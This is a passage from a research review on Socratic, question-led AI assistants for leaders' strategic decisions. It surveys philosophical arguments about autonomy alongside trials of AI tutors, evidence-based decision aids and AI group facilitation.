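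The assistant can sensibly explain terms and facts that the head could not work out, and leave her to connect them to her own decision. It should explain less as she learns more. How much she needs explained may also vary by topic. The former sales chief can probably answer hard questions about customers unaided, whereas a head who trained as an engineer might need the assistant to explain the customers but leave the safeguards to her. This is an inference from research on students, and nobody seems to have tested it on people in her position.

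### Keeping a judgement one's own

Leaders might have a reason to prefer questions to advice even if they learn nothing from being questioned. Koralus argues that AI presents people with a dilemma between agency, the ability to act effectively, and autonomy, the ownership of one's judgements. People face more choices than they can weigh, and those who refuse AI help may be overwhelmed, especially when their competitors accept it. But if they accept the help, the system's designers can decide how the choices are presented. For example, a laboratory head who works without AI could fall behind her rivals, but if she follows an assistant's advice on every release, its designers partly control her release policy.

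Koralus mainly criticises nudging, which means steering what people choose without removing any of their options. An employer nudges when it enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends the practice, says nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be framed somehow. Koralus replies that many changes of frame make little difference to what people choose. He also distinguishes frames that arose by themselves from those that somebody built for a purpose. But he accepts that people need some defaults, since nobody can think about everything.

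He also worries about how an AI's built-in picture of the world affects whole societies. Science and markets correct their mistakes because many people judge separately and respond to what happens. People do this less when one system frames everyone's choices. Tailoring the frame to each person doesn't help, because people who are nudged in different ways have no shared experience to complain about. By the same reasoning, if the heads of several AI laboratories relied on one assistant's advice about releases, they could all make the same mistake at about the same time.

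Questions are supposed to help people reach their own conclusions, and Koralus explains how with a standard example from philosophy. Suppose you believe that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at your watch justifies a belief about the time. Somebody then asks whether you know it is noon if your broken watch shows noon and it happens to be noon. Most people answer that they don't, and they revise their idea of knowledge. Although the question came from someone else, the change of mind is their own because they made it by their own standards.

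He attaches conditions to this. The assistant must itself be trying to find the truth, because a manipulator can also ask questions. It must also limit its questions, because asking endlessly would end in paralysis. It should draw on what he calls an inquiry complex, a structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers has learned to treat as important. This is hard to do for AI strategy, because decisions about releasing powerful models are recent, and people who worry about AI and people who doubt the danger find different questions informative.

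Koralus asks for several features in such an assistant:

- It helps users reach judgements that would survive further questions, with as little mental effort as possible.
- It takes its questions from communities that the user has chosen to join.
- It protects privacy strictly enough that people don't censor their own thinking.
- It resists tampering, such as text planted by outsiders to change its behaviour.
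- Users own and control it, so that no company or government can quietly alter what it asks.
- It learns from users and from other AI systems, with the users' permission.
- Its parts are replaceable, and rival assistants and sets of questions compete for users.

Privacy and control would matter a great deal to the laboratory head. She would tell the assistant about unreleased models and security flaws, and it would probably run on a model from her own laboratory, where the staff whose work she is judging may have trained it, or from a competitor that might gain from a delay.

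The argument is convincing against hidden steering but weaker against candid advice. An assistant that openly recommends a delay, gives its reasons and invites objections isn't exploiting a default or a frame. The head can weigh the reasons by her own standards, just as the person with the broken watch weighed the question. Koralus himself cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues as an early sign that AI can change people's views while supporting their autonomy. In that study, the AI used evidence-based arguments to talk people out of conspiracy theories. If a view changed in this way can still be the person's own, questions aren't the only way to preserve autonomy.

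### Socratic assistants for moral reasoning

Philosophers had already proposed question-led AI for moral decisions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu imagined a system that takes in a person's moral values and advises on what those values imply. Lara and Deckers objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020) that this leaves the user too passive. They proposed an assistant that would instead talk with the user and point out missing facts, unclear concepts and faulty logic, so that the user would get better at moral reasoning and still make the final judgement.

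If the laboratory head told the advisor that she values public safety over revenue, it would conclude that she should delay. The Socratic assistant would instead ask what she means by safety, and whether she would still rank it first if the delay meant laying off staff. Lara and Deckers care mainly about improving the person's reasoning, so they combine the argument about learning with the one about autonomy. Koralus puts more weight on ownership and on who controls the system.

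Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, like the idea of a Socratic partner but object to using only one. People are still working out what morality requires, they argue, and an AI that presents itself as a neutral guide treats too much of that as settled. They propose several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought, so that users meet real disagreement. For the release decision, one partner might press the head on duties to people an attack could harm, and another on what she owes to patients who would benefit from the model now. But she would then have more to think about and would have to choose between them herself, which brings back the first half of Koralus's dilemma.

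### Control without understanding

Questions can protect a decision-maker's autonomy without helping her learn. Suppose the head of the laboratory plans to release a model that anyone can download. Nobody pressures her, and the assistant's questions are balanced. Whenever it asks about possible harm, she replies that the laboratory would withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. Her judgement is entirely her own, but it never changes, and it rests on a mistake, because the laboratory can't recall copies from other people's computers.

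A leader who has just answered twenty questions without hesitation will probably feel that she understands her decision well, so she might not notice if her understanding is flawed. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper on explanation in science, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that the two are often disconnected, possibly among scientists too.

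Conversely, she could understand much of a decision that others control. A good written briefing could teach her that released copies are permanent and what follows from that, well enough for her to defend the point before any board. But if its writers had left out the risks that embarrassed them and set the approval form to "release" unless she objected, they would still control the decision.

In the case of the downloadable model, asking "How would you withdraw it?" might correct her misunderstanding while leaving the decision to her. When she tries to describe the steps, she may realise that she has no way to reach the copies. If she doesn't, the assistant should tell her.

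## What have trials of Socratic AI tutors found?

Several research teams have tested, mostly in mathematics, whether people learn more when an AI tutor asks them questions. The results range from no gain over a textbook to a modest gain over written explanations. None of the trials involved strategic decisions, but they offer evidence on whether people will answer an AI's questions, what they learn by answering, and how much longer it takes.

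### Questions compared with explanations

Asher and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using a tutor that had the answer and withheld it. They recruited 400 American adults online who could not yet set up a constraint equation, which expresses a limit such as a fixed amount of fencing. In the screening problem, a farmer has 200 feet of fence for a rectangular field beside a river. The side along the river needs no fence, so x + 2y = 200 is a correct answer.

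Participants then tried three problems: a yard with a gate, a yard with internal dividers, and a pen built from materials at two prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback:

- The correct-answer group saw the right equation and no explanation.
- The generic-explanation group also saw a diagram and a prepared account of why the equation was right.
- The personalised-explanation group saw all of that and, after a mistake, two or three sentences by an AI about what they had got wrong.
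- The Socratic group chatted with an AI tutor, which questioned them until they found the equation. It gave the answer only if they had not found it after six replies.

In one chat, the yard had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side. The participant first wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and the participant removed a whole side. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet, the participant wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

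The tutor brought people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Everyone then took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one had a missing side, like the farmer's field, and a challenge question combined several features.

| Feedback | Practised skills | Missing side | Challenge | Minutes of practice | Frustration (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
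| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups combined. If the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time (p = .048, just under the usual .05 cut-off). The Socratic group scored 6 percentage points above the generic-explanation group and 12 above the personalised-explanation group. The personalised group had everything the generic group had and more, so its lower score may be partly due to chance. If so, the combined comparison makes the Socratic tutor look better than it was.

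The advantage disappeared on the other two questions. People who had worked out how to subtract a gate were no better than anyone else at combining a gate with missing sides and different prices.

The Socratic group also practised for nearly twice as long. The other groups finished three problems in about seven minutes, so they could have tried perhaps three more in the extra time. Asher and colleagues did not test whether the extra practice would have closed the gap. They also point out that their tutor differed from the explanations in several ways: it made people try again, broke problems into smaller questions, responded to individual mistakes and used an encouraging tone. The benefit might come mostly from the second attempt, which software could require without asking any questions.

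Before the experiment, the researchers publicly registered their predictions that Socratic tutoring would bring no learning benefit, take much longer and feel more demanding to participants. Only the prediction about time was right. The Socratic group found the session less frustrating (by 0.39 SD) and less draining, and the reduction in drain was largest for people who started with the least knowledge. Wishful analysis is unlikely to explain results that contradicted the researchers' own predictions, but one experiment with a borderline result still needs repeating.

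The Socratic group rated themselves 0.52 SD better prepared for the test than the explanation groups did, but they scored higher on only part of it. A leader could likewise finish a session of questions feeling better prepared than they are.

### When students don't use the tutor

Socratic tutors have done less well in schools. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Some students practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with only a textbook and notes. Students with either chatbot did better during practice. On a later exam without AI, those who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints prevented this harm, but the students who got them learned no more than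 those who had practised without AI.

Nobody knows why the hints didn't do more. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. The experiment also shows why a test of any assistant has to include a stage where people work without it. For example, a laboratory head might write an excellent case for a delay with an AI's help but be unable to defend it to her board on her own.

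*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial, with detailed records of what students did with a Socratic tutor. The trial ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where struggling students already attended daily remedial mathematics sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which asked guiding questions and withheld answers. The other grades carried on as before, often with different practice software.

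Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in mathematics, compared with an average of about 0.3 SD for human tutoring programmes. The estimate for a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But that estimate covers the whole package of software, structured practice and AI. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on Khan Academy without the AI produces similar gains, so the AI, Khanmigo, may have added little.

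One likely reason is that students rarely messaged Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The most common kind, at 39%, was a number or short phrase in reply to one of Khanmigo's questions. These replies could reflect minimal effort, or just how people answer a tutor that asks short questions. The rest were clicks on suggested prompts, off-topic chat and messages such as "idk".

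Low use was an even bigger problem in a trial of an AI tutor for literacy with younger children. The children were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the children never used it enough to show whether it works.

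### How much credit the questions deserve

Some trials have found larger benefits from AI tutors, but it is often hard to tell how much the questions contributed. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, on 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform gave them a prepared hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, which was told to use Socratic questions. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the student saw it.

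When students tried the same question again, 93% were right after a chat with LearnLM, 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 65% after a hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test of learning because students hadn't discussed it. On that question, 66.2% were right after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

The comparison with hints shows that conversation helped, but not that Socratic questions did, because the human tutors' conversations helped too. LearnLM's questions might explain its lead of 5.5 percentage points over the human tutors. One tutor said she used to look for the student's misconception herself, whereas LearnLM asked students why they had chosen their answer. But the plausible range for that lead is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so there may be no real difference. The trial also can't show how LearnLM would have done on its own, because humans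 edited or rewrote about a quarter of its messages.

The effect of the questions is even harder to isolate in the largest university trial. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), teachers designed their own AI tools for courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The trial covered 7,200 students and measured learning mainly with supervised exams that ruled out AI help. Exam results improved by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students.

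Teachers in 19 classes built coaching agents that used some form of Socratic questioning, but they typically combined several tools, including practice tutors, simulations, role-play and help with finding course materials. Li and colleagues say that their trial lacks the statistical power to separate the effects of different designs. The gain can therefore be credited only to the whole approach of letting teachers build what they think their students need, and Socratic coaching may have produced much of it or none. The tools may also not have stayed Socratic in some classes. One teacher reported changing a prompt several times because the AI kept answering the discussion questions itself.

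A tutor can also help without a Socratic design. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring in a paid study of 2,383 students, invited regardless of subject. The students took specially written tests modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The prompts left the AI models largely free to choose how to teach. After one hour, students with AI tutors had improved about 6 percentage points more than those who had watched unrelated videos, and about as much as those with human tutors.

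The researchers, funded by the company Handshake AI, also rated the models' lesson plans, practice problems and teaching habits, such as asking students to explain themselves. Some models with poor ratings taught as well as the humans did. Nobody in the study practised alone for the hour, so the gain may have come more from practice than from anything the tutors said. Even if students do better with a Socratic tutor than with no tutoring, that doesn't show that the tutor's questions helped them.

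### Conditions for success

Comparing the more and less successful tutors suggests three conditions for Socratic tutoring to work. However, no trial has varied all three separately, and the trials also differ in other ways. For example, Asher and colleagues paid adults for a single session, while Khanmigo had to hold the attention of struggling schoolchildren for two years.

**People try the problem before they get help.** Asher's participants had to submit an equation before the tutor responded, and LearnLM's students had to answer a question. Their attempts showed what the tutor should ask about and what they had missed. An unrestricted chatbot lets students skip the attempt by asking for the solution.

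**The tutor steps in without waiting for a request.** People who have misunderstood something often don't know that they need help. Angel Chung, a doctoral student who built an AI tutor, says in The Hechinger Report that students can't ask the right questions to get the best tutoring. Khanmigo mostly waited for students to start a conversation. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically when a page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable increase in use. A tutor seems to need to do more than appear on the screen. Asher's tutor took people straight into a conversation about the mistake they had just made.

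Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this more active approach with over 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district. All used practice software called NUMI, but only some had its AI tutor, which guided students through the problem after mistakes. Students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right. They also spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each question in the first exercise and completed about one fewer question.

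A week later, the AI had raised scores by about 3 percentage points on the first exercise students had practised, but only among those who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. This gain was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no gain on the matching exercise they had not practised. The rule produced no clear gain by itself, but it gave students a reason to use the tutor's help properly, because they would have to solve the next question alone.

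**The learner can answer the questions, and has a reason to.** Breaking a problem into smaller questions helps only if the learner can answer them. Otherwise, the tutor replaces one question they can't answer with several, a danger that cognitive load theory predicts. Asher and colleagues expect little benefit for people who can already solve the problem or who lack the basics. Their study screened out people who could already do the task, so its participants may have been close to the ideal group.

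Students can tire of questions even when they can answer them. Human tutors most often edited LearnLM's messages to change the pace so that students didn't become exasperated, which was the reason in 44% of cases. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to dig deeper into a correct answer when the child only wanted to leave. An assistant for the laboratory head would need to notice when she has already dealt with a point, or she might start giving short answers to make the questions stop.

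### Open-ended work

The tutors described so far all helped people with problems that had a right answer. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2027), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, studied a task a little closer to strategy, because many answers could be good. They asked 20 graduate students in computing to invent mathematical problems about situations such as nine friends shaking hands at a party, then revise each problem with help from GPT-4o. In one session, the AI gave "Socratic" help by asking two questions about the draft. In the other, it gave "direct" help by offering two rewritten versions.

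Revision took about twice as long with Socratic help as with direct help, and the problems improved less. A rater who did not know which help the students had received scored each problem out of 8. Scores rose by an average of 0.72 points after Socratic help and 1.95 points after direct help. The difference was clearest in wording and originality. There was no reliable difference in whether the problems were correct and solvable, or in how much thinking they required. Students also found direct help more useful in practice.

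The study assessed only the revised problems, not what the students had learned. Some of the improvement after direct help may have come from GPT-4o's own writing, since students could copy its versions. One student found the direct help easier to act on but said the Socratic questions made them think more. Because the study had 20 participants and didn't test them working without AI, it can't show whether that extra thinking helped them later.

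The laboratory head faces the same trade-off if she has to write a release plan. Two draft plans from an AI would probably give her a better document sooner than two questions about her own draft. If she needs the document only for the record, the drafts may be better. But if she has to defend the plan and revise it as circumstances change, the document's quality is a poor measure of how well the AI has helped her.

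### What carries over to strategic decisions

Asher's tutor had the correct equation, and LearnLM had an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. A strategy assistant has no answer key, so it could stop questioning the laboratory head after a confident wrong answer as easily as after a right one. The 64% rate of resolving errors is therefore no evidence of how often an assistant would correct a leader's strategic mistakes.

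Feedback on strategy is also much slower, if it comes at all. Asher's participants found out within minutes whether their equation was right. Asher and colleagues think this matters for motivation as well as learning, because people enjoy overcoming a mistake and become more confident that they can do it again. The head might get the same satisfaction from settling on a plan, even if the plan is bad.

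Participants also practised on three fencing problems in a row and were then tested on similar ones. The head might decide on a few major releases a year, each with a different model, different rivals and different attackers. She would therefore need to transfer what she learned from one decision to the next, and the evidence from tutoring is weakest on transfer. Asher and colleagues found no advantage beyond the practised skills, and the NUMI tutor produced almost no advantage on unpractised material. Students tutored by LearnLM did better on the next topic than students who got hints, but each topic built directly on the one before.

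Tutoring research applies more directly to the factual parts of a decision, such as whether a laboratory can recall a model that people have downloaded, or what fine-tuning can do to safeguards. These questions have known answers, and an assistant could guide the head to them, much as Asher's tutor did with the gate.

The three conditions also seem sensible for the rest of the conversation, although nobody has tested them there. The head's session already meets the first two, because she gives her own reasons first and the assistant brings up the testers without being asked. When she can't say how likely a skilled attack is, the assistant could meet the third by asking narrower questions, such as who would want to misuse the model and what they would need to know.

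A laboratory could also create some of the missing practice by giving leaders invented release decisions with known mistakes planted in the briefing papers. After the leaders had practised with either questions or written advice, the laboratory could count how many mistakes they caught without the AI. This would measure how well they spot errors of fact and reasoning, but not how well they decide how much risk is worth taking.

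## What happens when an AI asks questions during a decision?

Tutoring trials measure what people learn, but the laboratory head also has to make a choice while using the assistant. Other experiments have studied this by giving people something to judge or decide and varying how an AI helped. In some, the AI asked questions. In others, it offered evidence without a verdict, or people had to give a reason before accepting its advice. Most of the decisions were small and had a right answer, so researchers could score them.

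### Explanations turned into questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 204 people judged the logic of socially divisive statements. One group had no help, one read an AI's explanation, and one got a question from the AI. The group that got questions was better at recognising flawed statements than either of the others.

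Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, reproduces one item, a statement that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. The statement's only support is the supposed repeal of a British equality bill from 2010. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too.

The AI had already classified the statement as illogical because one failed bill is little evidence about every other policy, and it built this question from that reason. The question puts the single bill next to the sweeping conclusion and leaves the person to notice the gap, whereas an explanation would state the reason. When the laboratory head says that the safeguards will hold because testers failed to break them, an assistant could similarly ask, "If one team failed, does it follow that every attacker will?"

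People in the experiment did worse with an explanation than with only a question, even though the explanations were always correct. But the questions came from the same always-correct system, and they gave strong hints. Few people who read "does it follow?" after a hasty generalisation will answer yes. If the system had misjudged a sound argument, the same sceptical wording might have led people to reject it. The head's assistant can't be sure which of her arguments are weak, so it would sometimes hint in the wrong direction. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong) can backfire.

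### Evidence for and against

An AI can also give people evidence to weigh instead of a verdict. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

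Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI", or hypothesis-driven support, and argues that it matches how people make decisions. Someone who meets a puzzling fact thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence about each, and settles on one for the time being. A recommendation fixes their attention on a single option and also makes them work out whether to trust the machine. The usual AI explanations don't help much with this, because they give reasons for the recommendation but few for the alternatives.

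Miller proposes evaluative AI for rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore and a person is accountable. The release decision fits that description. Evaluative AI is closely related to question-led assistance because it leaves the conclusion to the user, but it relies more on evidence than on questions.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of question-led assistance on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and estimated how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction.

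The researchers expressed the evidence as a number called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the earlier example, safeguards pass a new round of attacks 90% of the time if they are going to hold and 20% of the time if they are going to fail. A pass is 4.5 times as likely if they are going to hold, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or about +1.5. The weight of an alarm is the natural logarithm of 0.10/0.80, or about −2.1. An alarm should therefore move the head's estimate further than a pass would, though she might not guess this from the percentages.

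The hypothesis-driven group made more accurate decisions than the other two. They also overrelied on the AI less than the group that saw its predictions, although their answers differed from the AI's slightly more often when it was right.

Le and colleagues calculated their weights from the sale records of nearly 2,000 houses. No comparable record exists for releases of powerful AI models, so the head's assistant would have to estimate figures such as the 90% and the 20% itself. This could bring its opinion back in as numbers that look like neutral evidence.

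### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A later experiment found no such gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets included misleading words, and the AI's output was right 70% of the time. The researchers analysed 290 people in five groups:

- One group had no AI.
- One saw a yes-or-no recommendation.
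- One saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty.
- One saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations.
- The hypothesis-driven group could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

The groups differed reliably in their pattern of mistakes but not in their accuracy. Benk and Miller measured this pattern using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the decision criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one. The decision criterion is how much evidence they need before they accept a theme as real. Someone with a low criterion catches more real themes but also accepts more false ones.

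An invented example shows why this matters. Two reviewers each assess 100 models that are safe to release and 100 that are not.

| | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 80 | 30 | 150 of 200 |
| Strict reviewer | 70 | 20 | 150 of 200 |

H is the share of safe models that a reviewer approves, and F is the share of unsafe models they approve. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F), and the criterion is −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. Both reviewers have a sensitivity of about 1.37, but the lenient reviewer's criterion is −0.16 and the strict reviewer's is +0.16.

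Both reviewers are right 75% of the time, but their mistakes have very different consequences. Under the payoffs in the earlier release example (+10 for a safe release, −40 for an unsafe one and +4 for a delay), the lenient reviewer's decisions total −40 and the strict reviewer's total +340. A trial that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

In the experiment, all three groups that saw recommendations had lower criteria than the group without AI. The difference was 0.19 for a plain recommendation, 0.21 when people could explore alternatives, and 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 lower, which could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

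These results suggest that tools for exploring alternatives may not undo the effect of a recommendation people can already see. If the head's assistant recommends a release and then asks her good questions, she may still need less evidence to approve it than she would have before the recommendation.

Whether a lower criterion is better or worse depends on which mistakes do more harm. People without AI were very cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, where zero means no lean towards yes or no, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The hypothesis-driven group also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those with a plain recommendation. Their tool gave them evidence to explore but didn't ask them questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about question-led assistance.

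### Making people think before they accept

Other designs keep the recommendation but make people think first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and doctors use some of them, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. People saw its suggestion only if they clicked for it in one design, after making a choice they could then change in another, and after a 30-second wait in the third.

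People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still accepted some bad advice they would have avoided on their own. Miller adds that overall performance did not improve reliably.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The audience that preferred Prudence was imagining a helpful friend, and might have liked her less after an hour of working with her. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, so a laboratory can't assume that every leader would benefit equally.

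*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which students in a university data science course spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: a made-up theory or source, irrelevant data, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, of 129 students, about half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the rest also had to write a brief justification for each decision.

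Students who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 41% for those who wrote justifications. The two groups accepted 81% and 86% of the sound suggestions, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring written justifications therefore made students more selective without making them suspicious of every suggestion.

Among students who didn't simply accept all eight suggestions, the median time spent deciding was also longer with justifications, at about five minutes compared with two minutes without.

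Many of the justifications were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding", or relied on a general rule such as "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the AI's claim that the change would improve the flow. Students who rejected the faulty inference usually identified what was wrong with it, but those who rejected irrelevant data or an unsuitable structure often wrote only that the change was unnecessary. The experiment shows that the requirement worked, but not why. Some students may have chosen better just because they read each suggestion more slowly.

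These findings are consistent with the earlier evidence that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Tao's students were judging someone else's suggestions, whereas a leader who explains why she favours a release is defending her own position. "Why accept this?" may therefore be a good question to ask her about an AI's advice, but a riskier one to ask about a plan she already likes. Nobody has directly compared the two uses of the question.

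### Chatbots that help people reflect

The chatbots for personal dilemmas described earlier dealt with choices that are more like strategic decisions, because they have no right answer. This also made the chatbots harder to evaluate, and none of the studies measured decision quality.

Park and colleagues recruited 80 people to consider the dilemma between professional success and work-life balance, and analysed data from 78 of them. Each person either wrote a diary entry or talked to one of three chatbots, which gave advice, only asked questions, or combined questions with information ("informed inquiry"). Two raters who did not know which version a person had used counted the reasons and strategies discussed.

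People in the informed-inquiry group gave significantly more reasons than people in any other group. Those who talked to the question-only chatbot often found its questions hard to answer, and some felt the conversation "wasn't really going anywhere". This is further evidence that an assistant needs some knowledge to ask useful questions. But the study measured how much people reflected rather than how well, and a long list of reasons can include bad ones or ideas the chatbot supplied. People's ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between the groups.

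The researchers also released Gradschool.chat, their assistant for people choosing a research direction. Across 223 conversations, users responded positively to about 65% of its messages, which is a measure of satisfaction. The assistant may have worked best for users who already wanted to be asked questions. People who expected direct answers engaged about half as much.

The study of PROBE, the scoring framework from Tarvirdians and colleagues, also measured reflection but did not test questioning. Its chatbot stayed passive while 40 people wrote about a major decision, such as whether to have children. On average, participants covered 3.2 of the seven categories of thought, and about 80% of participants gave details or reasons for fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated the breadth and depth of their reflection at nearly 4 out of 5. If leaders overrate their thinking in the same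 way, an assistant can't rely on them to say when they have considered enough.

In the later trial of Reflecti-Mate, Tarvirdians and colleagues compared the simple version, which follows a prompt, with the one that keeps a profile of each user's thoughts. The 128 participants were facing real decisions, but the researchers did not ask them to decide. The trial measured the language participants used and how helpful they found the questions.

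Analytical words came to dominate people's language with the simple chatbot, even if they had begun by writing mostly about their feelings. With the profile-based chatbot, people mixed analytical, emotional and intuitive language more evenly. The measure was crude, since the software counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition. Of the people who used the profile-based chatbot, 72% agreed that its questions helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the simple one. There was no reliable difference in whether people felt the questions helped them elaborate.

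It is unclear whether a more even mix would help the head of a laboratory, whose nerves before a launch may reflect a real danger or just a bad week. The simple chatbot finding may matter more to her, because it shows that open, neutral-sounding questions can still change which considerations people dwell on. Ten participants across the two versions also complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

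### An AI facilitator for groups

Leaders rarely make major decisions alone, and the people involved often know different relevant facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help groups combine what they know. They assigned 414 people to 138 groups of three, and each group chose among three candidates for a university post.

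The task was a "hidden profile", in which the best choice becomes clear only when people share what they know. Each group member saw four ratings per candidate that everyone saw and two that nobody else saw, so the group held ten for each candidate. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's information pointed to a different candidate. A release decision can have a similar structure. The testers may know about one weakness, the lawyers about another, and the sales team what customers would tolerate.

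One set of groups chatted without a facilitator. In a second, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member could see. In a third, one AI facilitator addressed the whole group. The AI followed the conversation and chose among three kinds of message: a summary, a prompt to someone who had said little, or a devil's-advocate argument for a neglected option. A model scored how helpful each would be from 0 to 100, and the facilitator sent a message only if the best score was above 70. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

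Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With AI, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so in the individual version, and the same number did in the group version. For each version, the odds of success were 2.69 times as high as without a facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Combining the two versions narrowed the interval to between 1.28 and 5.64. A rough calculation from the combined counts puts the improvement between 7 and 41 percentage points, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

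This is the most encouraging result for a strategy assistant, because the AI helped without having the answer. But the groups' task had a correct answer, which they could recognise by counting ratings once they had shared them. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether such facilitation helps when there is no correct answer or no decisive fact to bring out.

A group counted as successful only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to agree unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter. Such persuasion was useful in this task, which paid a bonus for unanimous correct votes, but it could be harmful on a board where the dissenter is the only person worried about the safeguards.

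The evidence on information sharing is mixed. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a reliable increase, yet they chose correctly just as often. People rated the shared facilitator more favourably on most questions, and some disliked that the private ones told each member different things.

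The AI also summarised and argued, so the trial can't show whether its questions caused the improvement. The trial also didn't compare the AI with a trained human facilitator. Córdova and colleagues mention an earlier study in which AI facilitation increased information sharing but did not reliably improve accuracy, so their result needs repeating, preferably with people who work together.

### What the studies measured

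The table compares the experiments that tested a form of help. A dash means that no time is listed.

| Study | Task | Outcome measured | Effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Judge the logic of statements | Recognising flawed statements | Better with questions than with explanations or no help | – |
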